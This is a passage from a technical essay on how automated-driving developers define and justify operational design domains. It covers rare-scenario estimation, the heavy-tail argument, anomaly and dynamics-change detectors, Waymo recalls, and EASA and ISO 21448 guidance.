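All these methods assume that records are independent. Eriksson points out that butterflies of the same species cluster together, so it is more plausible to treat the days of an expedition as independent than the individual butterflies. Similarly, a car that drives through hail for five minutes may store 60 windows of five seconds each, which makes hail look well recorded even though the fleet encountered it only once. If each of the 40 types in the example lasted for several windows, an analyst who counted windows would find f₁ = 0 and estimate the missing mass as zero. Counting the trips on which each type occurred would give f₁ = 40.

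*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Patel and Jung tested whether a car detector that uses lidar (laser distance measurement) kept its share of false detections below a limit when distance, weather or dataset changed. Showing that the share is below a limit α with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/α independent units with no false detections. At the stricter confidence level they used, a limit of 1 per cent takes 368 units. The part of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, that they set aside for these tests contains thousands of frames but only 67 recorded scenes of about 20 seconds each, and only 9 to 12 of those scenes are in rain. Of their 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted frames, but only 5 did when they counted whole sequences. Even the scenes may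 not be fully independent, because some come from the same drive on the same day.

The methods also assume that future records will come from the same conditions as the log. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios found in mountains. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that a list of scenarios may be complete when experts draw it up but incomplete by the time the vehicle is deployed, for example because of new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, or human drivers who change their behaviour around automated cars. A type of scenario that did not exist when the fleet gathered its data had a probability of zero, so no estimate from that log can allow for it. Neurohr and colleagues conclude that developers must monitor vehicles throughout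 their service life and keep updating the list.

### The heavy-tail argument

Developers can find scenarios, fix the failures they cause and drive on to find more. This works well if a moderate number of rare scenario types account for most of the risk. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, has argued since 2018 that this condition may not hold. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average, and the developer tests it for a billion miles.

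In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developer encounters each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. In the second world there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

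The Good–Turing estimate gives the same result. In the second world, about 990 kinds of surprise would occur exactly once in the billion miles of tests, so the estimate is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles. In the first world, the expected number of such kinds is less than 0.1. A developer could therefore tell the two worlds apart from the test records if someone had recognised and classified every surprise.

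*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) applies the argument to iterative scenario discovery. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who bases its simulations on 100 million miles of recorded driving. About 37 per cent (e⁻¹) of the events that occur once per 100 million miles would be missing from those records. If there are many such events, the vehicles will often encounter one. Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough of them before deployment may cost too much. They propose that developers deploy when they have reasonable grounds to expect safety, then use near misses and other field reports to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

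Both of Koopman's worlds are hypothetical, and one of his slides puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The examples show how badly testing could go, but not which world is more like real traffic. Koopman argues in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that companies have in practice accepted that they cannot catch every rare case, since their robotaxis call on remote human assistants. This is suggestive, but a company might also use assistants because its software still struggles with fairly common situations.

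### A limited number of causes

The best answer to the heavy-tail argument comes from VVM, a German research project on testing automated vehicles. Its researchers look for "criticality phenomena", factors associated with greater danger, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable, and that each leaves traces in a growing body of data. If both are true, repeated searches will eventually stop finding new phenomena, even though traffic keeps producing new scenarios. In this view, an unusual crash is a new combination of familiar factors. *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* (Schoenawa and Neurohr) describes a fatal crash as a combination of 16 known phenomena, including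 night, rain, tram rails, dark clothing and a road user who ran a red light.

The project listed 166 phenomena. *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021) reports that the researchers could look for 116 of them in 12,394 accidents from GIDAS, a German accident database. Hidden road users or objects, for example, played a part in 2,701 accidents, or 22 per cent. Accident records can therefore contain traces of most of the listed phenomena, but the search cannot show that the list is complete, because the researchers looked for phenomena they already knew about. The 2023 report describes the evidence for the two assumptions as "non-conclusive".

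Galbas (2020), also presenting the VVM approach, gives a more general reason to expect a limited number of phenomena: humans manage to drive safely, and they transfer patterns they have learned to new situations. But the ability to transfer patterns could equally explain how people cope with an unlimited number. Koopman, for example, did not need to have met the situation before to slow down for a dog in the road. He describes slowing because something about it looked odd, and only then realising that it was straining against a leash he could not see.

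Even a short list of causes has an enormous number of combinations. With 166 phenomena, there are 13,695 pairs, about 750,000 triples and roughly 10²² sets of 16. A log can contain every phenomenon and still lack almost all of the combinations. The missing mass is then low for single phenomena and high for combinations, just as it was when the fleet's analyst merged types. The low figure is the relevant one if engineers can predict a system's behaviour in a combination from its behaviour with each cause separately. Rain and darkness may simply add up to a shorter range of vision. In Koopman's harder example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a portable one involve the same three elements, but in the second case the car must wait until the worker turns the sign.

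The VVM approach is therefore a good way to organise what testers already know, and it gives them plausible combinations of conditions to simulate without waiting for those combinations to happen. It doesn't refute the heavy-tail argument as applied to systems that depend on context in ways their developers cannot predict.

### Tracking the rate of surprises

Developers can look for evidence of a heavy tail during testing. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, proposes measuring how often surprises arrive. The idea comes from software engineering, where teams have long used the falling number of newly found bugs to decide when a program is ready for release. A surprise is a gap in the requirements or the ODD, such as a condition nobody realised the vehicle would have to handle, rather than an ordinary programming error. A safety driver's takeover may indicate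 a surprise, but an engineer has to investigate the cause before counting it.

Koopman's two worlds show what such a record might look like. If the developer fixes each kind of surprise after its first appearance, the expected numbers of new ones are:

| Stretch of testing | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 million miles | 63 | 100 |
| Second 100 million miles | 23 | 100 |
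| Third 100 million miles | 9 | 100 |
| Tenth 100 million miles | less than 1 | 99 |

After 300 million miles, the developer would have little doubt about which world the tests resembled. Real traffic probably contains both common and very rare surprises, so the rate would probably fall at first and then level off. That level would be a rough estimate of the remaining risk.

Unlike the coupon-collector method, the measure requires neither a list of types nor a guess about their number. The 3/p rule still applies. If a fleet has driven 100,000 hours without a surprise, the true rate could be as high as one per 33,000 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet a surprise about every three days.

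The count also has to refer to the same vehicle in the same surroundings. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. A developer that updates its software weekly has to argue that last month's surprises are still relevant to the current version. Fixes may also fail, so a surprise that the developer has recorded and closed can recur.

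The measure depends most of all on people looking for surprises. The blog post recommends investigating near misses and odd behaviour even when they did no harm. Suppose the lane camera misreads the markings in heavy spray, and the driver corrects the steering without reporting it. The surprise never enters the count, and the low rate makes the camera look ready for conditions it cannot handle.

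## Conditions that the data do not reveal

A driver who corrects the steering in heavy spray knows about a problem that the camera's maker doesn't. The maker might still find it by searching its logs for odd records or by asking experts what could go wrong. Each method finds some missing conditions and overlooks others, depending on why they are missing.

### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

In the broad sense, an unknown unknown is a safety-relevant condition that nobody has listed, looked for or recognised in the data. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) use the term in much the same way, for operating scenarios that a system's design and validation did not account for. They attribute these to unpredictable human behaviour and the strains of regular use.

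Whether something is unknown also depends on the person. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a detector that recognises a traffic sign in one video frame and misses it in the next. The engineers can see the failure but may not know which factor caused it.

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, define unknown unknowns more narrowly, as scenarios that were absent from development and testing and that come from a change in the system's dynamics without a shift in the distribution of the data. The dynamics are the rules by which the measured quantities affect one another over time. Papernotes' summary of the same title gives a formal version, in which the measured values keep their usual distribution for some period but the coefficients of the equation that links them change.

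Suppose a mechanic connects an aircraft's control cables the wrong way round. The pilot moves the stick left and right equally often, as before.

| Stick and roll | Cables correct | Cables crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Stick left, aircraft rolls left | 50% | 0% |
| Stick right, aircraft rolls right | 50% | 0% |
| Stick left, aircraft rolls right | 0% | 50% |
| Stick right, aircraft rolls left | 0% | 50% |

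A detector that checks the stick and the roll separately finds nothing unusual, because each is still to the left half the time, but one that checks them together finds only pairs that are new to it. "Without a shift in the distribution" can therefore only mean the distribution of each variable on its own, or of values at single moments. This fits the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Banerjee and Gupta used according to Papernotes and which in its usual form compares one variable at a time. If whole stretches of data had exactly the same distribution before and after the change, no calculation on those data could reveal the change, including theirs.

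Crossed cables fit both definitions if nobody tested for them. If the maker of the lane camera never considered heavy spray, it fits only the broad definition, because spray changes the brightness and contrast of the images. Banerjee and Gupta would call it an ordinary anomaly. A jammed control surface can fit the formal version of the narrow definition even though engineers have rehearsed it many times and nobody would call it unknown.

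Machine-learning researchers also use the term "unknown unknowns" for wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence, as in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. By this definition, the same fog can cause an unknown unknown for one classifier but not for another that reports its uncertainty. The broad definition is better for describing operating conditions because it doesn't depend on the model or on how the condition shows up in the data.

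### Why a condition is missing

A condition may not have occurred while the fleet was logging. Koopman compares this to studying a lottery through a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample has a 0.3 per cent chance of including a winner, and an analyst might conclude that there is no such prize. By the 3/p rule, the sample would need about 880 million tickets to have a 95 per cent chance of including a winner.

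More data of the same kind do not help if the way of collecting them rules the condition out. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear such clothing. Another thousand hours of dry roads without roadworks would have added few yellow coats. (The ferry that cancels its stormy sailings has the same problem.)

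Other conditions occur, but no sensor measures them. Suppose a car logs air temperature, rainfall, brightness and speed. One night it crosses a wet bridge, and the next night the bridge has a thin sheet of ice. Both times the log records 1 °C, no rain, darkness and 80 km/h. With typical friction coefficients of 0.5 for the wet road and 0.1 for the ice, the car would need about 50 metres to brake to a stop on the first night and 250 metres on the second. A longer log adds more of these identical records, and no method that uses only these four variables can distinguish the wet bridge from the icy one.

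The car needs another measurement, and *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), from the German VVM project, lists several that would help: the thickness of the water film, the share of the road covered with ice, and the friction between road and tyres. Kaakai and colleagues also describe gaps of this kind, which they call "novelties". They point out that a monitor that cannot recognise such a condition from a system's inputs may still detect its effect when the output leaves its allowed range.

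Even if the maker adds a thermometer for the road surface, the ice can still disappear from the data when software merges similar records. Suppose a resolution cell in the tool by Christensen and colleagues runs from −2 to 3 °C and holds forty records at 2 °C and one at −1 °C. The average is 1.9 °C, and the tool keeps only a record nearest to it, so it keeps one at 2 °C and the freezing road is not kept as a separate record. Narrower cells would help, but more data would not, because new records would fall into the same cells. The tool also stores the identifiers of merged records, so an engineer can go back to them. In a related example from Koopman, a system trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as either.

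Cleaning the data can remove all evidence of a condition. For example, if a traffic sign flickers in and out of detection, the flicker is likely to be lost, because programs often smooth out changes that last a single frame. Suppose the sign is electronic and its lights pulse too fast for the eye to see, so a camera with a short exposure sometimes catches it dark. If an analyst's script deletes every single-frame dropout as a sensor fault, it deletes the evidence that the camera has trouble with pulsing signs. Running more data through the same script would not recover that evidence, but checking the raw recordings could, if they were kept.

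Some conditions arise only after logging has ended. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives the example of sensors that change as they age. Suppose the maker of the lane camera collects its log from new cars. Five winters later, grit has scratched the windscreens, and the scratches spread the light of a low sun across the image. The log contains low sun, but only through unscratched glass. The maker might have discovered the problem by logging the same cars for longer, but not by adding more new cars.

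### Waymo's construction zones

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled 3,871 automated driving systems in June 2026 because its cars could enter construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. It reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

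Six of the events happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. In a statement reported by Quartz (2026), the company called both the restriction and the recall voluntary.

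Freeway construction zones are a familiar condition. These had signs or cones, and the Phoenix closures were planned. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If a car recognised the zone and entered it to avoid something else, the condition was known and the car handled it badly. If the car did not recognise the zone, its engineers still knew about construction zones in general, but perhaps not about the features that made this one hard to recognise. The combination of cones and another hazard may also have been new to them. Waymo does not name the other hazards, so an outsider cannot judge how unusual the combination was.

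A description derived from logs can miss conditions that the system failed to recognise. If software labels each stretch of road using the car's own perception, it will log an unrecognised construction zone as ordinary freeway. More driving would add more mislabelled zones. An analyst could find them by comparing the log with road authorities' lists of closures. Waymo's remedy for such failures included better ways to identify planned zones.

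Twelve of the thirteen events happened on two days, so several cars may have encountered the same closures. If so, the events cover only a few sites, just as sixty windows recorded during one hailstorm count as one encounter with hail.

Two other Waymo recalls are clearer examples of known conditions. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars could detect both the water and the bus, so adding these conditions to a list would not have corrected the response.

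These recalls cannot show how common unknown unknowns are. A company can recall a system only after identifying a defect, so recalls mostly involve conditions that someone can already name.

### Koopman's definition of an edge case

Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or lack, even if it is common on the road. Heavy parkas are an edge case for a system trained only on summer driving, and high-visibility vests are one for a system whose developers avoided construction zones. Under this definition, a company can't dismiss a failure by saying that the situation was rare. Koopman also argues that a rare event still needs attention if it could cause severe harm, and that a dangerous event is a safety problem even if it hurt nobody.

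Koopman goes further and says that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle means it has met an edge case. This seems too broad. Waymo's car detected the flood water and may have continued because of a badly chosen rule. If every mistake is an edge case by definition, the term doesn't help in deciding whether to collect more data or change the response. Koopman expects some readers to object, but thinks the real disagreement is about whether better training is possible.

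Koopman's argument against relying on more data is stronger. Many edge cases are unusual combinations of ordinary things, and some depend on local knowledge. His examples include roads closed for a foot race and students who get off the bus and run across a busy road just before lectures start. Adding training data may also fail to correct a mistake. He cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that such mistakes are hard to remove from systems that learn the whole task, from sensor data to driving.

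Koopman considers the remote assistants who help robotaxis essential for handling edge cases. But the car must detect that it needs help, and he notes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. A car that mistakes a construction zone for open road has no reason to request help. Even if it does, the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the situation. Waymo's remedy of giving assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone therefore addresses only part of the problem.

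### Searching for rare records

An algorithm can search a log for unusual records without a list of what to look for. Le, Manhardt and colleagues tried this on 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe (*Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, 2025). They cut the drives into six-second windows starting every three seconds. For each window they recorded the change in speed, rain, sun glare, image blur, road surface, lane keeping and risk of collision. They divided the change in speed by the highest speed in the window, so braking from 30 to 10 km/h counts as 0.67 and braking from 200 to 180 km/h as 0.1.

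The algorithm, Deep Isolation Forest, is a variant of Isolation Forest, which identifies records that a few random splits can isolate. Isolation Forest splits on one variable at a time and can miss unusual combinations of values. Deep Isolation Forest first transforms the records with 50 neural networks that have random weights, then splits the results.

Nobody had labelled the windows, so the researchers wrote rules to identify suspicious ones, such as "severe rain on a dry road" or "bad lane keeping in severe rain". The rules selected 550 windows, about 2 per cent of the dataset. Of the 100 windows that Deep Isolation Forest ranked as most unusual, 84 matched the rules, compared with 65 for the ordinary version and 12 for a random choice of 100 windows.

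If the rules select 2 per cent of the dataset, 100 random windows should include about two matches and would almost never include the 12 reported. Depending on which figure is right, the algorithm found either 7 or 42 times as many matches as random selection. The paper also says that the algorithm detects 84 per cent of the rule-based anomalies, but 84 per cent is the share of the top 100 windows that match the rules. Those 84 windows are only 15 per cent of the 550 rule-based anomalies.

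The rules describe conditions that people had already thought of, using the same variables as the algorithm. A match therefore shows that the algorithm can find known anomalies. Any unknown ones would be among the 16 windows that matched no rule, mixed with false alarms, and a person would have to watch the video to tell them apart. When the researchers watched video from the highest-ranked windows, they found real hazards, including a car that braked suddenly because the vehicle ahead changed lanes without signalling.

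This kind of search can recover conditions that an analyst has merged into a common type or discarded as noise, if those conditions look unusual in the chosen variables. "Severe rain on a dry road", for instance, may be a labelling error or the first seconds of a storm. The search cannot distinguish the icy bridge from the wet one or find a condition that is not in the log.

The number of alarms depends mainly on how many records the analyst flags. If a new window starts every three seconds, flagging 2 per cent of them gives 24 alarms per hour of driving, or 2,400 in 100 hours. Le and colleagues did not measure how many of those would be false. Someone who reviews only the top 100 has far less to watch but will miss most of the anomalies, including most of those that match the rules.

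### Searching for unexplained failures

Le and colleagues looked for unusual driving, whether or not a system failed. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looked for failures that the known conditions did not explain. Their aim was to find triggering conditions, circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour in a system that has no fault or breakdown. They studied a lidar detector that sometimes missed objects. The method has five steps:

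1. Experts draw a Bayesian network of the conditions that they think affect the detector. The first version included weather, road condition, light, reflections and two ways in which an object can be only partly visible: occlusion and truncation.
2. Software estimates the probabilities in the network from 80 per cent of the data.
3. In the other 20 per cent, the software looks for outcomes that are improbable under the known conditions. It flags a scene if more than 5 per cent of the objects in it have outcomes among the rarest 5 per cent.
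4. Experts examine the flagged scenes and suggest conditions that the network lacks.
5. The researchers add a suggested condition and repeat the test. If the software now flags fewer scenes, the suggestion has some support.

For example, a lidar rarely misses a nearby car in plain view. If a scene contains 20 such cars and the detector misses three, 15 per cent of the outcomes are rare, and the experts would look at the scene.

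The software flagged 3.68 per cent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to review. The experts examined the runs with the most flagged scenes. For missed objects, there were 62 scenes, and the experts suggested a new condition in 33 and found none in the other 29. The researchers had enough labels to test three of the suggestions:

| Suggested condition | Outcome it might affect | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
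|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | Missed objects | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density | Reflection | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road | Missed objects | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle parked, stopped or moving | Missed objects | +29.0% | Rejected |

The result for road type was inconclusive because the data included 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. Traffic density is an unsurprising discovery, but the experts had left it out of their first network. A more unusual suggestion, cars loaded on a trailer, appeared in five scenes, but the researchers could not test it because nobody had labelled it.

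If all 29 unexplained scenes were due to chance, 47 per cent of the flagged scenes were false alarms. Adee and colleagues caution that a scene without an explanation may still contain a triggering condition, so experts may have wrongly dismissed some of the 29 as noise. The accepted condition is also uncertain, because traffic density may be a proxy for a third variable missing from the network.

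Because the method uses outcomes, it can reveal some conditions that no sensor measured. The icy bridge has ordinary values for temperature, rain, brightness and speed, but a stopping distance of 250 metres is very unusual for those values. An expert who looks at the scene may think of ice even though the log has no column for it. The method can also find a dangerous minority of cases within a common type. But the failure has to happen first, and someone has to label the objects that the detector should have found. The method can overlook failures that are common in both parts of the data, because they will not count as rare, and it cannot find conditions that never occurred while the log was being recorded.

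### Searching for changed dynamics

Ice also changes how a car responds to its brakes, and SPIE-AD, a detector by Banerjee and Gupta, looks for changes of this kind. According to Papernotes, it fits a short equation to each window of sensor data and uses the coefficients from normal operation to set an interval by conformal calibration. It raises an alarm if the coefficients from a later window differ too much from the normal ones.

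For example, suppose that on a wet road 10 units of brake pressure slow a car by 1 metre per second squared and 40 units slow it by 4. The coefficient, deceleration divided by brake pressure, is 0.1. On ice, 40 units slow the car by only 1 metre per second squared. The car has often recorded each of these readings separately, but the coefficient has fallen to 0.025, so the detector could raise an alarm even if its training data contained no ice. If the driver crossed the ice without braking or steering, the data might contain no sign of it.

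Banerjee and Gupta tested the detector on eight benchmarks. The training data contain ordinary anomalies but none of the changes in dynamics that the detector is supposed to find, while the test data contain both. Six benchmarks are simulated and two use real recordings. The detector beat the competing methods on all eight. Papernotes gives the scores for six of them, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100:

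| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin delivery) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Medtronic (real blockage in a drug-delivery tube) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy (real seizures) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The scores are much lower on the real recordings. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 70 means that three in ten alarms are false and the detector misses three in ten anomalous records. A competing method also scored 80.3 on F8Stuck, so detectors that work directly on the sensor data can sometimes find these changes, as the crossed cables suggest. None of the eight benchmarks comes from a road vehicle.

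The study also gives a reason to distrust the scores of many earlier detectors. Researchers often use "point adjustment", which counts every record in an anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flagged at least one of them. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, 100 of which form one anomalous stretch, and a detector flags one record in that stretch and ten normal ones. Its precision is 1/11 and its recall is 1/100, so its F1 is about 2%. Point adjustment counts all 100 anomalous records as detected, which raises the F1 to about 95%. Banerjee and Gupta show that simple methods without any training can match or beat leading detectors if researchers use this adjustment and tune the alarm threshold on the test data.

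In principle, SPIE-AD can detect conditions that never occurred during logging, that arose afterwards or that the sensors did not measure, as long as they change how the measured quantities affect one another. It cannot detect low sun in the lane camera, because glare does not change how the car moves. An alarm also does not identify the cause, so an engineer still has to work out whether the problem is ice, worn brakes or a faulty sensor.

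False alarms could be frequent. According to Papernotes, the researchers choose settings that keep more than 80 per cent of the training points inside the interval. If a car analysed a new window every six seconds and 10 per cent of normal windows fell outside the interval, it would raise a false alarm every minute on average. An engineer could widen the interval, but the car would then miss smaller changes.

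### Structured hazard analysis by experts

Experts can think of conditions that do not appear in any data. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that do not come from faults, gives road-vehicle engineers a list of scenario factors to start from. According to Adee and colleagues, it also recommends exploratory methods such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) when engineers do not understand well enough how a system interacts with its surroundings. In STPA, engineers draw a diagram of what controls what, then consider whether each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, happened in the wrong circumstances, came at the wrong time or lasted for the wrong length of time. They then look for conditions that could lead to each dangerous case.

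In Waymo's flood case, the car did not stop when it should have, and in the school bus case, it stopped but drove on too soon. A team could have written down both possibilities before either recall. But it might also have written down hundreds of others, and the important ones are easier to pick out after the recalls.

Experts can also use reasoning to identify combinations of conditions that a log would almost certainly lack. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) describes a steep valley with ice near the bottom. A car slides down one side, up the other and then backwards into the valley. The car behind has left a long gap but also slides to the bottom, and the first car runs into it. Planning for this everywhere would mean leaving a kilometre between cars, which other drivers would not tolerate on a warm summer day. Experts can therefore raise false alarms too, by calling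 for precautions against conditions that almost never occur.

Data can help to identify unnecessary precautions. Adee and colleagues' experts included truncation in their first network, but removing it changed the number of flagged scenes by only 0.45 per cent. The researchers called this result inconclusive and wanted more data before dropping truncation. They also say that STPA cannot measure how strongly a condition affects a system, which is one reason they used a Bayesian network. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for expert analysis as a whole, because nobody can count the imagined hazards that would never have mattered.

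Expert analysis can address any of the causes of missing conditions, but only for conditions that the experts think of. It is especially useful for conditions that no sensor measures, because it can take place before logging begins. If an expert thinks of ice at that stage, the maker can fit a sensor for the road surface. The maker could also fit the sensor a year later, but the first year's records of icy bridges would probably remain indistinguishable from those of wet ones.

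## From conditions encountered to conditions permitted

The maker of the lane camera could combine all the conditions its fleet has recorded with those its experts thought of, and publish the result as the camera's ODD. The ODD would then permit use in every condition the fleet has encountered, but the log provides only part of the justification for that.

### The missing premises

To get from "the camera has operated in these conditions" to "it may operate in them", the maker needs at least five premises about each condition:

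1. The camera operated in the condition, and the log identifies the condition correctly.
2. The camera performed well enough there, without a driver making up for its mistakes.
3. It did so in enough independent cases to rule out luck.
4. Future cases will resemble the recorded ones in everything that affects the camera, and the camera itself will not change.
5. The failures that remain are acceptable, given the harm they could do.

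A log of conditions is evidence for the first premise. It may also show how many cases there were, but not how the camera performed in them.

Suppose the log has 20,000 windows, and 3,000 of them are foggy because many customers commute through the same valley. The camera misreads the markings in 180 of the foggy windows (6 per cent) and in 17 of the others (0.1 per cent). The first premise holds for fog, but the second fails. More commuting through the valley would add foggy windows and make fog seem even more clearly part of the domain.

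If the analyst labels every condition the fleet encountered as inside the domain, conformal calibration also limits how many foggy windows the region can exclude. With a 10 per cent limit on false exclusions, the region may reject on average at most 2,000 of every 20,000 future windows, so it must accept on average at least 1,000 of the 3,000 foggy ones.

A clear motorway at dawn in midsummer is the opposite case. The camera would work well, but nobody in the fleet has driven in those conditions, so the first premise fails. That means only that the log doesn't support permitting them. A region derived from the log still excludes them, so the camera would switch itself off on an empty road in good light.

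Christensen and colleagues concede that their region shows where data are dense, not what is safe, and this applies to both cases. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe the affinity as "a measure of proximity to known safe conditions", which is true only if someone has already shown that the recorded conditions are safe.

### Evidence that would fill the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure performance in each condition. Suppose the maker will accept a failure rate of at most 1 per cent:

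| Condition | Windows | Failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 17,000 | 17 | Permit, if the remaining failures are not too harmful |
| Fog | 3,000 | 180 | Exclude, or improve the camera |
| Midsummer dawn | 0 | – | Test: about 300 independent cases without a failure would be enough |

To count the failures, someone has to compare the camera's output with the true position of the markings. Few fleets log that position.

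In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly allows developers to specify narrower operating ranges for the learned part than for the system around it, to keep the learned part where its performance meets the requirements. EASA also suggests looking for regions of the ODD where errors are concentrated, then redesigning the system or limiting its use there.

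The last premise needs a hazard analysis as well as failure rates. Suppose the camera misreads the markings in one window in 1,000, both on an empty straight road and at roadworks with oncoming traffic. If one misreading in 1,000 leads to a crash on the empty road and one in ten does at the roadworks, the crash rates are one per million windows and one per 10,000. The maker might permit the empty road and exclude the roadworks, although the camera performs equally well in both.

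Experts can also exclude a condition before any failure occurs. They might rule out visibility below 100 metres because a car at motorway speed could not stop within the distance the camera sees. The kernel method's limit on affinity at labelled outside conditions can't replace such a rule, and Christensen and colleagues describe it as a complement to exclusions that experts specify. It is safest for an exclusion to override the region, however many records lie nearby.

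Christensen and colleagues suggest basing the affinity limit on how serious a failure would be. They take the idea from aviation's Development Assurance Levels, which require more rigorous development where a failure would do more harm. Those levels don't specify an affinity, so an engineer still has to choose the limit and justify it.

### The EASA concept paper

Issue 2, from March 2024, sets out objectives that EASA expects to use in future approvals, but it is not binding. It uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the part that contains the learned model. A developer should define the variables of the ODD, their ranges and the dependencies between them, and specialists should review all three for correctness and completeness.

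The data should also be complete and representative with respect to the ODD. EASA suggests dividing the space of conditions into boxes and counting the records in each, but expects most assessments to need extensive expert judgement. If a developer defined the ODD from the same records, few boxes would be empty, even if the records left out relevant conditions.

In June 2026 EASA published a proposed Issue 3 and invited comments until 12 August. Issue 2 covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work alongside them. According to EASA's announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. This makes the edge of the domain more important, because a pilot beside the system can take over when conditions change, but a system without a human user needs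 its own safe response.

The two issues seem to set much the same requirements for derived descriptions. Christensen and colleagues list eleven objectives in Issue 2 to which they say their method could contribute. They give a counterpart for each in Issue 3, although the numbering has changed and the proposal restructures at least one of them. They do not claim that the method complies with any objective.

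*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the opening chapters of Issue 3, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for tracing each output to a written rule, because a developer can at least show that the output occurred within declared limits. The proposal also lets systems gain experience in "shadow operations". For the lane camera, this could mean running it at dawn without letting it steer, which would supply records from a condition the maker has not yet permitted.

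For a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) drew up questions to put to developers. One is "What should the system not be used for?" Developers can't answer it from a log, because people may have used the system for things it should not be used for.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The lane camera has examples of all four kinds:

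| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Fog, once the maker has counted the failures | Clear daylight on a marked road |
| **Unknown** | Low sun, hidden in the group "motorway, dry, daylight" | Midsummer dawn, before anyone considers it |

Developers try to make known hazardous scenarios safe and to find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe (2026) describes this as a cyclic search for events that trigger hazards, and notes that the standard does not explicitly support managing datasets.

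A derived description can help developers move scenarios from "unknown" to "known", but only if someone examines the records. The low-sun windows, for example, were in the log from the start. The description doesn't show whether a scenario is hazardous.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard also covers misuse. This matters for logs from products that customers can switch on anywhere. If the maker intended the camera for clear weather, 3,000 foggy windows are evidence of foreseeable misuse. The maker might respond with a warning or an automatic cut-off, but adding fog to the ODD would be perverse.

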